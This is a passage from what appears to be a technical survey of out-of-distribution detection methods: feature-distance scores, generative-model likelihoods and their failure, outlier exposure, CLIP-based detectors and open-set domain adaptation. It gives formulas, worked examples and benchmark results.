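$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{b\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stored vectors, $m$ the number of features and $b$ a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of equal length lie on the surface of a sphere.

The formula suggests that a small random sample can replace the full record if $k$ shrinks in proportion, since $k/n$ stays the same. Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by keeping 1% of the features, from about 13 pictures per class, and reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10. The average FPR95 fell from 54.7% to 54.3% with a standard network, and rose from 38.5% to 39.2% with a network trained to give pictures of the same class similar features. Sampling also reduced the time per picture from about 10 milliseconds to 7, the same as for the softmax baseline.

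Dividing each feature vector by its length matters more here than for the Mahalanobis distance. Without it, FPR95 was 61 percentage points higher, because known pictures had longer feature vectors and therefore lay further apart.

On the standard network, the nearest-neighbour score missed 11% of texture images and 78% of scenes, while the energy score missed 54% of textures and 65% of scenes. The nearest-neighbour detector, which relies on stored features, ranked first in Mondal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison but did poorly on unknown images close to ImageNet's classes.

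Results conflict on whether comparing an input with its nearest neighbours works better than comparing it with a Gaussian summary. Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance on their ImageNet network, far worse than the 54.7% for their nearest-neighbour method. Across the 44 networks of Müller and Hein, the Mahalanobis distance did better on average, with 42.5% against 48.9%. Results can differ even for the same network design. On photographs of plants and animals, a Mahalanobis detector for the transformer ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 17.6% in the tests of Sun and colleagues and 2.1% in those of Wang and colleagues. How a network learned its features seems to matter at least as much as the choice of distance.

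### ViM: features and logits together

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a record of the training features with the logits. Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of the feature space so that the constant terms of the last layer disappear. They then use 200,000 training pictures to find the directions in which known features spread most, keeping 1,000 directions when there are 2,048 features. The part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside this main subspace is its residual, $r$. They multiply its length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that for training pictures the result is on average as large as the top logit. This "virtual logit" joins the ordinary logits $f_i$ in a softmax, as though it belonged to an additional class for unknown inputs:

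$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha \lVert r \rVert)}{\sum_i \exp(f_i) + \exp(\alpha \lVert r \rVert)}$$

If a dog and a raccoon both produce logits of 6, 2 and 2, no score based on the logits alone can distinguish them. If the virtual logit is 6 for the dog and 9 for the raccoon, their ViM scores are 0.49 and 0.95. The ViM score ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha \lVert r \rVert + E(x)$, the virtual logit plus the energy.

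On one ImageNet network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 0.866 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.785 for energy. It did best on textures (0.989), which had the largest residuals, and ranked only third on photographs of plants and animals, which had the smallest. Like every method in this family, ViM depends on the network's features, so it cannot separate a raccoon from a dog if the network gives both the same features.

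### What each method has to keep

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. At 2,048 features per image and 4 bytes per number, a nearest-neighbour detector that stores the features of every image needs about 10.5 GB. Storing a 1% sample takes about 105 MB, roughly as much as the ResNet-50 network itself. A Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 means (8.2 MB) and a 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix (16.8 MB), or about 25 MB in total.

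The table lists these sizes next to the average FPR95 that Müller and Hein measured across 44 ImageNet networks and five unknown datasets. The sizes are for 2,048 features, although the number of features varied among the networks they tested.

| Score | What the system keeps | Size | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing | none | 52.7% |
| Energy | nothing | none | 53.0% |
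| Nearest neighbour | all training features | 10.5 GB | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | class means, one covariance | 25 MB | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | class means, one covariance | 25 MB | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus an overall mean and covariance | 42 MB | 41.8% |
| ViM | 1,000 directions, an origin, one constant | 8 MB | 41.9% |

A larger record did not improve detection, and the largest in the table gave the worst results. Its individual feature vectors may also reveal something about the people in the training pictures.

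All these methods, like the density and reconstruction scores below, need the training set to build their record. After that, they score inputs one at a time, as the logit-based methods do.

### Likelihood and its failure

A generative model offers another kind of record. It learns a probability density $p(x)$ over whole pictures, and the hope is that unfamiliar pictures will get a low density, or likelihood. One type, the normalizing flow, uses an invertible function $g$ to turn a picture into a vector with a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a Gaussian:

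$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

Training raises this quantity for the known pictures. The finished system then needs a second network beside the classifier, but no stored pictures.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihoods in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.46 bits and photographs of house numbers 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per picture. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging five flows did not remove the effect. However, a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10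 pictures the lower likelihood.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow on this pair. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, did about as badly, at 0.064. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same failure.

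Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to spread. The pixel values of house numbers have roughly the same averages as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less, so the house numbers "sit inside" the training distribution. Suppose, for example, that the training data follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 3,072 independent dimensions. The log density then falls by half the squared distance from the centre. The squared distance averages 3,072 for training data but 1,536 for data with the same centre and half the variance, so the second set's log density is 768 higher on average. As this account predicts, making pictures greyer raised their likelihood. The paper's derivation is approximate, however, and covers only a restricted type of flow.

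Foreign data can score too high, so a detector can reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. The typicality score in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) is the gap between an input's log-likelihood and the average for held-out training data, and it also has a version for groups of inputs. Another remedy corrects for compressibility, because likelihood closely follows how well an ordinary image compressor can shrink a picture. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, this correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.063 to 0.835. But when the training and foreign datasets were swapped, a case where plain likelihood had worked, it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771.

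Kamkari and colleagues ask why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers even though it gives them such high densities. They explain that probability equals density times volume, so a density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth wide gives a probability of only 0.001. House numbers vary in fewer independent ways than photographs of objects, so the model can place a high but extremely thin peak of density around them. The detector they propose uses the model itself to estimate the number of independent directions of variation around each input, and accepts the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. The AUROC rose to 0.936 for house numbers and stayed at 0.987 for the reverse pair, but reached only 0.655 for photographs of faces.

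Some researchers blame poor training instead. Kamkari and colleagues object that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave lower likelihoods to the images it generated than to handwritten digits. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) adds that partly trained flows detect unfamiliar inputs better than fully trained ones in most cases.

Even a perfect density model need not be the best detector. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, known data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unknown data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Ranking inputs by their true density under the known distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model centred far below zero gives 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more likely to be unknown. Choosing that model requires knowing on which side of the known data the unknown inputs will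 lie.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compares each input with a memory bank of known inputs. Before computing the likelihood, it disturbs the input more strongly the less it resembles them. This corrected the ranking even when the flow received meaningless noise in place of the picture. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the comparison with the memory bank rather than from what the flow learned about pictures.

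### Reconstruction

Reconstruction methods damage or compress an input, restore it with a model trained on known data, and measure how much the result differs from the original. Lu and colleagues describe some that hide parts of a picture and fill them in, and others that add noise and remove it with a diffusion model. A model trained on dogs, frogs and birds should restore a picture of a raccoon badly. ViM's residual is a simple linear case, because it measures what is lost when a feature vector is reduced to its main directions.

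Reconstruction errors can identify unfamiliar inputs that likelihoods miss. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model's likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.064 for house numbers, but Kamkari and colleagues obtained 0.876 from the same model's reconstruction errors. For faces, they obtained only 0.630. The method also used a separate pretrained network to compare the original and reconstructed pictures, so it did not rely on the known training data alone.

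## Using outside data: example outliers and large pretrained models

Training a classifier on dogs, frogs and birds penalises it only for confusing those three classes. The loss has no term for raccoons, so the network's output for a raccoon is a by-product of learning to separate the known classes. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, gives this as the reason ordinary training leaves models overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, since nothing in it makes the decision boundary conservative. If so, a score such as energy or the Mahalanobis distance can only use whatever differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs the network happened to learn.

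The Gaussian example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* supports this view, because no amount of known data can be used to tell which side of that data the unknown inputs will fall on. That information has to come from outside, either from examples of unfamiliar inputs or from a model already trained on a much larger collection.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add the missing term to the loss. The classifier trains on labelled pictures of the known classes together with unlabelled pictures of other things. The second part of the loss pushes its predictions for these outliers towards an even spread over the $K$ known classes:

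$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. Suppose the three-animal classifier gives a picture of a sofa probabilities of 96%, 2% and 2%. The outlier term is then 2.62, whereas an even split would give 1.10, the lowest possible value. After training, the system scores each input on its own with the maximum softmax probability, so only the developer needs the outliers.

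For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from a large collection of small web pictures and removed those that also appear in CIFAR. Training with these outliers raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. The outliers did not have to resemble the unknown test inputs. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis when natural photographs served as its outliers. A version of the method for generative models also reduced the likelihood failure described earlier, raising the AUROC for house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758 for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

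The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Fifty thousand of the web pictures worked almost as well as a larger supply, but a CIFAR-100 classifier that used CIFAR-10 as its outliers hardly improved. Known pictures with added noise did not help either, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues got better results after making the outlier text look more like the known text, because otherwise the network could separate the two by superficial cues.

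*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method falls short when the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are very subtle. Random photographs, for example, were not very informative about manufacturing defects, because a scratched screw looks much more like a good screw than like an unrelated photograph.

### Outliers made from the known data

Collecting outliers takes work because the pictures must be varied and any that show known classes must be removed, so some researchers generate outliers instead. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a generative network to produce pictures near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the resulting classifier on real outliers raised the AUROC to 0.972.

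*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers as feature vectors rather than pictures, because features have far fewer dimensions. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with one covariance shared by all classes, as the Mahalanobis detector does. It then draws random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps those whose density is below a small cut-off, which lie around the edge of the class. An extra loss term trains the network to separate these virtual outliers from known objects by their energy.

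In a test on object detection, where a network finds and labels the objects within a picture, VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the energy score alone. Accuracy on known objects did not fall. None of the methods in that comparison used real outliers, so it doesn't show how well virtual outliers replace real ones. VOS also adds no outside knowledge. It relies on unknown objects lying just beyond the known classes, and it can't help with a raccoon whose features fall in the middle of the dogs' features.

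### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

A classifier in service receives real unknown inputs, but they arrive unlabelled and mixed with known ones. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe such a mixture as

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unknown inputs. Their method, WOODS, trains the network to accept as little of the mixture as possible, subject to two limits. It may reject only about 5% of the labelled known pictures, and its classification loss must stay below a fixed bound.

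Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled pictures are unknown. Under the first limit, the detector must accept about 855 of the 900 known ones, so it can reduce the total it accepts towards 855 only by rejecting unknown ones.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained on a labeled half of CIFAR-100 and mixed pictures from the other half with unknown pictures, which made up 10% of the mixture. Averaged over five unknown datasets, their method, WOODS, had an FPR95 of 11.5%. Outlier exposure's was 18.9% with the same mixture, even though it treats every picture in it as an outlier. The energy score, which used no mixture, had an FPR95 of 72.1%.

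SAL, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first picks out the likely outliers and then trains on them. It starts from a classifier trained on the labelled pictures. For each unlabelled picture $i$, it computes the gradient $g_i$, which describes how the classifier would change if it learned from that picture with its own predicted label. The filtering score is

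$$\tau_i = \langle g_i - \bar{g},\, v\rangle^2$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of the labelled pictures, and $v$ is the direction in which the gradients of the mixture differ most from that average. Known pictures should have gradients close to the average, so the unknown ones largely determine $v$. SAL sets a cut-off so that most labelled pictures, for example 95%, score below it. Unlabelled pictures that score above it become candidate outliers. SAL then trains a second classifier to distinguish these from the labelled pictures.

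On CIFAR-100, SAL's average FPR95 was 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the best version of WOODS and 42.8% for ASH, the best method without a mixture. However, Du and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the five test datasets, using a mixture that contained pictures from that same dataset. The 1.88% therefore measures how well SAL detects a kind of unknown that was included in its training mixture. Even under these conditions, near unknowns were harder to detect, with an FPR95 of 29.7% when 50 CIFAR-100 classes were treated as known and the other 50 as unknown.

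As a control, Du and colleagues replaced the predicted labels of the unlabelled pictures with random ones. The FPR95 rose from 1.88% to 57.4%, which is worse than the result for ASH, which uses no mixture. A picture of a dog, a known class, can produce as large a gradient as a raccoon when it is labelled "frog", so the filter no longer selects the right pictures. SAL's result therefore depends on the classifier's predictions as well as the unlabelled data, and SAL should work less well where known classes are hard to tell apart.

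The filter's error rates fit this explanation. With textures as the unknown inputs, it wrongly selected 1.8% of known pictures and missed 17% of unknown ones on CIFAR-10. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 3.7% and 30%. At the CIFAR-100 rates, if 100 of 1,000 pictures were unknown, the filter would select about 103 pictures, 70 of them unknown.

### When the real unknowns differ from the examples

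Katz-Samuels and colleagues also trained WOODS on a mixture whose outliers were random web images, and tested it on the same five datasets. With 10% outliers, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was about 54%, compared with 11.5% when the outliers came from the test dataset. This was still better than the energy score's 72.1%, but the benefit varied greatly between datasets. WOODS missed 15% of one set of scenes and 72% of house numbers.

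For outlier exposure, having the right kind of outlier mattered more than excluding known pictures from the outlier set. The method missed about 45% of unknown inputs when it trained on random web images with no known pictures among them, and 19% when it trained on a mixture that was 90% known pictures but included the right kind of outlier.

SAL's performance dropped less on CIFAR-10, where its average FPR95 was about 7.5% after training on random web images and 0.7% after training on matching outliers. But on CIFAR-100, even a small mismatch hurt performance. When the mixture and the test used the same collection of photographs, cropped in one and resized in the other, SAL's FPR95 was 43.1% or 19.3%, depending on which set was cropped.

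Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested these methods on recognizing diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The 1,600 outliers were varied photographs from ImageNet-O, a set chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, and the unknown test inputs were cars, textures and flowers. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.826 for flowers. Fine-tuning the network to give outliers a high energy, which Liu and colleagues proposed along with the energy score, reached 0.952. The softmax baseline was poor, but Shah gives two figures for it, 0.415 in the table and 0.58 in the text.

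WOODS reached 0.762 for flowers, slightly less than the 0.794 of a classifier trained without outliers that had a separate yes-or-no output for each disease. WOODS was also unstable to train. In early runs, the penalty for breaking the two limits grew out of control and accuracy fell by 20%, until Shah capped the penalty and loosened the limit on false alarms.

Training the classifier with an extra "unknown" class made up of the 1,600 outliers gave a nearly perfect AUROC on all three test sets. Shah treats this as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers, but outlier exposure used the same pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues had found such a class less effective than outlier exposure. The apple-leaf task may suit an "unknown" class unusually well, since almost any other photograph looks different from a close-up of an apple leaf. None of the tests included an unfamiliar leaf disease,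 the kind of unknown that would matter most to a grower.

### Comparing images with class names

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from pairs of web images and captions. One network turns an image into a vector $v$, another turns a text into a vector $t$, and training brought the vectors of matching pairs together. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, CLIP can then classify an image by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a dog":

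$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, unrelated to SAL's filtering score. The user supplies a list of class names and needs no training images, except some known images to set the threshold.

MCM uses the highest of these probabilities as its score. Like other softmax scores, it can be high for an unfamiliar input that resembles one known class much more than the others. Suppose a raccoon's similarities, already divided by the temperature, are 5 for "dog" and 2 each for "frog" and "bird". The top probability is 91%, so MCM accepts the raccoon as a dog.

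NegLabel adds many names from outside the known classes, selected from a text database by their distance from the known names. Its score is the known names' share of the total. If "badger" is one of the added names and has a similarity of 7 to the raccoon, that share drops to 13%. The list therefore doesn't need to include "raccoon", only a name that fits the raccoon better than "dog" does.

CLIPN learns a "no" prompt and a second text network that represents the absence of a class. It can then compare how well a picture matches "a photo of a dog" with how well it matches the learned opposite. Unlike MCM and NegLabel, CLIPN needs further training. All three can score a single image, whereas OT-DETECTOR, another image-text method, gives results that depend on the batch size.

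*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on older and newer tests. When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were treated as known, the usual unknown datasets had become too easy to show differences between good methods. The team therefore built ImageNet-X, which divides the 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones and separates closely related classes, such as Dalmatians (known) and Great Pyrenees (unknown). Both halves come from the same dataset, so they don't differ in style. The table gives the AUROC.

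| Method | Usual ImageNet tests | Harder ImageNet tests | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.528 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
| CLIPN | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.559 |

NegLabel came first on the usual tests but last on ImageNet-X, probably because it favours names far from the known classes, and the unknown classes in ImageNet-X are close to them. The harder ImageNet tests use the same two collections that Zhang and colleagues used as near unknowns. On these, an ordinary ResNet-50 with the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.76, higher than those of MCM and NegLabel, although Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores for the two collections and Noda and colleagues pooled the collections. Training on large amounts of web data did not by itself make near unknowns easy to detect.

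Adding restyled, corrupted and newly collected pictures to both halves of ImageNet-X lowered every method's AUROC but barely changed the methods' ranking. On the satellite images, whose classes are types of building and land use, every method did little better than chance.

CLIP also did poorly on the wildlife pictures, correctly classifying only 8% of the known animals in pictures from the cameras used for training. A method called CoOp, which learns the wording of the prompt from 16 pictures per class, raised this to 41%. But CoOp was worse at detecting unknown animals, with an AUROC of 0.714 compared with 0.764 for MCM, even though both used the same detection score.

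### Features from large pretrained models

A large pretrained model can also supply features to a simple detector without class names, or serve as a teacher for a single-domain classifier. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 combinations of model and task. They left all the models unchanged, including the DINOv3 family of image models and the Qwen3 family of language models.

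They compared two detectors. One is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all known inputs, regardless of class. Ren and colleagues had subtracted this same quantity from the class distances as uninformative background. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses it to estimate the slope $s(z)$ of the log density around an input's features $z$, and how that slope changes nearby:

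$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\text{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

For a standard Gaussian with many dimensions, typical points have $T$ near 1, while the centre, where the density is highest, has $T = 0$. ReSCOPED treats an input as suspicious if its $T$ is rare among known inputs, so a high density alone does not make an input look familiar.

Detection of near unknowns improved with larger models, and the difference between the detectors almost disappeared. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.864 with the smallest DINOv3 model to 0.970 with the largest, and ReSCOPED scored 0.969 with the largest. With 200 ImageNet classes as known and two difficult collections as unknown, the average AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.887 for Mahalanobis and from 0.614 to 0.882 for ReSCOPED. In the reverse CIFAR test, with CIFAR-100 as known, ReSCOPED reached 0.943.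 Ren and colleagues had needed to fine-tune on labelled images to reach 0.944.

In language, the clearest gain was on CLINC150, which tests whether requests outside an assistant's supported list can be detected. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, to 0.903 with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest Qwen3 tested. But larger models did not do better on every test. In distinguishing film reviews from other text, BERT reached 0.965 and the same Qwen3 model reached 0.951. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.997 to 0.983, as the size of the DINOv3 model increased.

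Both detectors are label-free, but they still need unlabelled known inputs to learn what is normal. The Mahalanobis version also stores a mean and a covariance matrix, which take up about 26 MB for the 2,560 features of that Qwen3 model. Once fitted, the detectors score one input at a time. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds per request on a consumer graphics card, and the score is ready before the language model begins its answer.

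### What counts as unknown for a model trained on the web

For large pretrained models, "outside the training data" is hard to define. CLIP has almost certainly seen raccoons, with captions that name them, and few users could check what else its training data contained. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a class as unknown if it is not on the user's list of classes for the task. A raccoon is then unknown to a screen for dogs, frogs and birds, even if CLIP has seen many raccoons. They also point out that "unknown" in this literature usually refers to images, even when a method uses the names of possible unknown classes.

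This answer works for a screen that only has to refuse anything not on the list, but it changes what the tests measure. Before training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed outlier images that overlapped with their test data. Nobody can easily do the same for a finished model trained on web data, so a high AUROC may mean that the model recognised a class from its pretraining data.

The satellite results fit this suspicion, since CLIP classified those images poorly and detection was close to chance. The wildlife results fit it less well, because NegLabel reached 0.787 there even though CLIP correctly identified few of the animals. To settle the question, researchers would need unknown classes that were demonstrably absent from pretraining, such as a newly discovered disease, which would have no established name for NegLabel to add and no captioned pictures for CLIP to have learned from.

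## Open-set and universal domain adaptation with source and target data

A screen that works with one camera can fail with another. Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, using Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object in three domains, which are Amazon product pictures, DSLR photographs and webcam photographs. Ten classes were known, and eleven others served as unknowns. Their fixed screen was an older open-set classifier that rejects a picture if no known class reaches a set probability. With DSLR photographs as the source and Amazon pictures as the target, it rejected about 98% of the unknown objects but correctly classified only 6% of the known ones. The cut-off was the software's default, and a lower one would have accepted more objects, both known and unknown.

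Ordinary domain adaptation has the opposite fault. DANN trains a second network, the domain discriminator, to tell source features from target features, and trains the feature extractor to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart. If this succeeds, the two sets of features have the same distribution, so the features of any raccoons in the target must fall among those of the dogs, frogs and birds. Saito and colleagues tested this on three transfers between collections of digits, with 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as unknown ones. DANN raised average accuracy on known digits from 58% to 69%, but reduced the share of unknown digits rejected by the same fixed screen from 66% to 15%.

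Negative transfer occurs when adaptation makes a model worse. It also happens when source classes are missing from the target, as in the partial VisDA test where DANN lowered accuracy. Some researchers conclude from these failures that the whole model has to adapt to its new environment while still allowing for unknown classes.

A bound by Fang, which Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, shows where the difficulty lies. In simplified notation it reads

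$$\frac{R^t(h)}{1-\pi} \;\le\; R^s(h) + 2\,d\big(P^t_{\text{known}}, P^s\big) + \Delta + \Lambda$$

Here $R^t$ and $R^s$ are the expected losses of the classifier $h$ on target and source, and $\pi$ is the share of target inputs that are unknown. $\Delta$ compares the losses from calling target and source inputs "unknown", and $\Lambda$ is a remaining term. The distance $d$ involves only the known part of the target, whereas DANN reduces the distance between the source and the entire target. Reducing $d$ requires knowing which target pictures belong to known classes, which is what the screen is supposed to determine. The methods below therefore alternate between guessing which pictures these are and adapting the model to that guess.

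### Assigning target pictures to known classes

Panareda Busto and Gall (2017), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation*, treat the guess as an assignment problem over all target pictures at once. Let $d_{ct}$ be the squared distance between the features of target picture $t$ and the mean of source class $c$. The variable $x_{ct}$ is 1 if the picture goes to that class, and $o_t$ is 1 if the picture counts as an outlier, at a cost of $\lambda$:

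$$\min_{x,\,o}\; \sum_t \Big( \sum_c d_{ct}\,x_{ct} + \lambda\, o_t \Big) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_c x_{ct} + o_t = 1, \quad \sum_t x_{ct} \ge 1$$

The first condition requires every picture to be either assigned to exactly one class or marked as an outlier. The second requires every class to receive at least one picture, so the method assumes that no source class is missing from the target. Unless the second condition forces a different assignment, a picture goes to the nearest class if its squared distance is below $\lambda$ and becomes an outlier otherwise.

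The cost comes from the target data as well:

$$\lambda = 0.5\,\big(\max_{t,c} d_{ct} + \min_{t,c} d_{ct}\big)$$

Suppose the squared distances range from 2 to 20, so that $\lambda$ is 11. A photo of a dog in fog, at 4 from the dog mean, counts as a dog, and a raccoon at 14 counts as an outlier. If someone adds a page of handwriting at 40, $\lambda$ rises to 21 and the raccoon also counts as a dog. Whether a picture counts as an outlier can therefore depend on every other picture in the collection. In their 2019 paper, Panareda Busto and colleagues made the factor 0.5 adjustable but mostly left it at that value.

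The method next finds a matrix $W$ that moves the source means $S_c$ towards the target pictures $T_t$ assigned to them, by minimising $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t,c} x_{ct}\lVert W S_c - T_t\rVert^2$. It then repeats the assignment with the moved source data, and usually converges after three to five rounds. Finally, it trains linear classifiers on the moved source pictures. In this early version of the task, the source includes ten extra classes under the single label "unknown", and the method rejects a target picture if the classifiers give it that label.

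Accuracy averaged over the six pairs of Office domains, with "unknown" counted as an eleventh class, was 68.3% without adaptation, 77.4% with DANN and 82.9% with the assignment method. Removing the outlier option lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, probably because unfamiliar target pictures could already be assigned to the source's own "unknown" class.

Unknown source pictures also seem to matter a great deal for ordinary alignment. When Saito and colleagues ran the same Office test without them, DANN lowered the accuracy of the fixed screen from 40.6% to 29.5%, while the assignment method combined with the same screen reached 75.0%. With features from VGGNet, a deeper network, DANN made little difference (66.4% against 65.3%), so better features can also reduce negative transfer.

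### OSBP: pushing target pictures away from a boundary

Collecting unknown source pictures is expensive, because they have to be varied enough to convey what "unknown" covers. Saito and colleagues designed their 2018 method, OSBP, to do without them. The network has $K$ outputs for the known classes and one more for "unknown". On labelled source pictures it learns with the usual classification loss $L_s$. On unlabelled target pictures, with $p$ as the probability of "unknown", the loss is

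$$L_{\text{adv}} = -t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p), \qquad t = 0.5$$

The classifier $C$ minimises $L_s + L_{\text{adv}}$, which draws $p$ towards 0.5 for every target picture, while the feature extractor $G$ minimises $L_s - L_{\text{adv}}$, which drives $p$ away from 0.5. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient as it passes back from $C$ to $G$, so one backward pass can train both parts.

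The target pictures split into two groups because of the slope of $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to the "unknown" logit, which is $p - t$ if the other logits stay fixed. The extractor is trained to increase this loss, so with $t = 0.5$ it moves a picture with $p = 0.6$ towards "unknown" and a picture with $p = 0.4$ towards the known classes. The loss rises equally in both directions, from 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ to 1.20 at $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$. If $t$ were 1, the slope would be negative for every picture, and the extractor would push all target pictures towards the known classes, as DANN does.

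Whether a target picture first leans towards "known" or "unknown" depends on how closely it resembles the source pictures. The source loss keeps $p$ low for known source pictures, so target pictures with similar features get a low $p$ too, while pictures unlike anything in the source can get a high one. If a picture first leans the wrong way, nothing in the loss can correct it. For example, if fog makes a dog look so odd that its $p$ starts at 0.6, training pushes it further towards "unknown".

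Once trained, OSBP rejects a picture if "unknown" is the most probable of the $K+1$ outputs. Training pairs each batch of source pictures with an equally large batch of target pictures. On Office, training ran for 500 passes through the data. OSBP scored 80.4% on the test where the fixed screen scored 40.6%.

On VisDA, six kinds of vehicle were the known classes and six other kinds of object were the unknowns. OSBP with VGGNet features rejected 90% of the unknown pictures, while the fixed screen rejected 38%. Average accuracy on the vehicles rose from 55% to 61%, although accuracy on cars fell from 67% to 49%. OSBP still labelled some photographs of people and horses as motorcycles, and Saito and colleagues point out that motorcycle pictures often contain people.

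OSBP can also put the boundary in the wrong place even when it learns good features. In a test on house numbers where source and target came from the same collection, OSBP rejected only 19% of unknown digits. When Saito and colleagues applied the older fixed screen to OSBP's features, the rejection rate rose to 93%.

### UAN: weighting each picture by its chance of being shared

OSBP assumes that the target contains every source class as well as unknown classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation*, by You and colleagues, drops these assumptions and introduces the Universal Adaptation Network (UAN). UAN aligns the two domains as DANN does, but gives each picture a weight that should be high only if its class appears in both domains.

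The weight combines two signals. A separate discriminator, which takes no part in the contest with the feature extractor, estimates the probability $d'(x)$ that a picture comes from the source. The other signal is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 for a fully confident prediction and $\log K$ for an even spread over the $K$ source classes. For target and source pictures, the weights are

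$$w^t(x) = d'(x) - \frac{H(p)}{\log K}, \qquad w^s(x) = \frac{H(p)}{\log K} - d'(x)$$

For example, a target picture of a dog that looks fairly source-like might have $d' = 0.6$ and class probabilities of 96%, 2% and 2%. Its normalised entropy is then 0.18 and its weight is 0.42. A picture of a raccoon with $d' = 0.3$ and probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has a normalised entropy of 0.86 and a weight of −0.56. The dog picture therefore counts far more in the alignment than the raccoon picture. At test time, UAN labels a picture "unknown" if $w^t(x)$ is below a threshold $w_0$.

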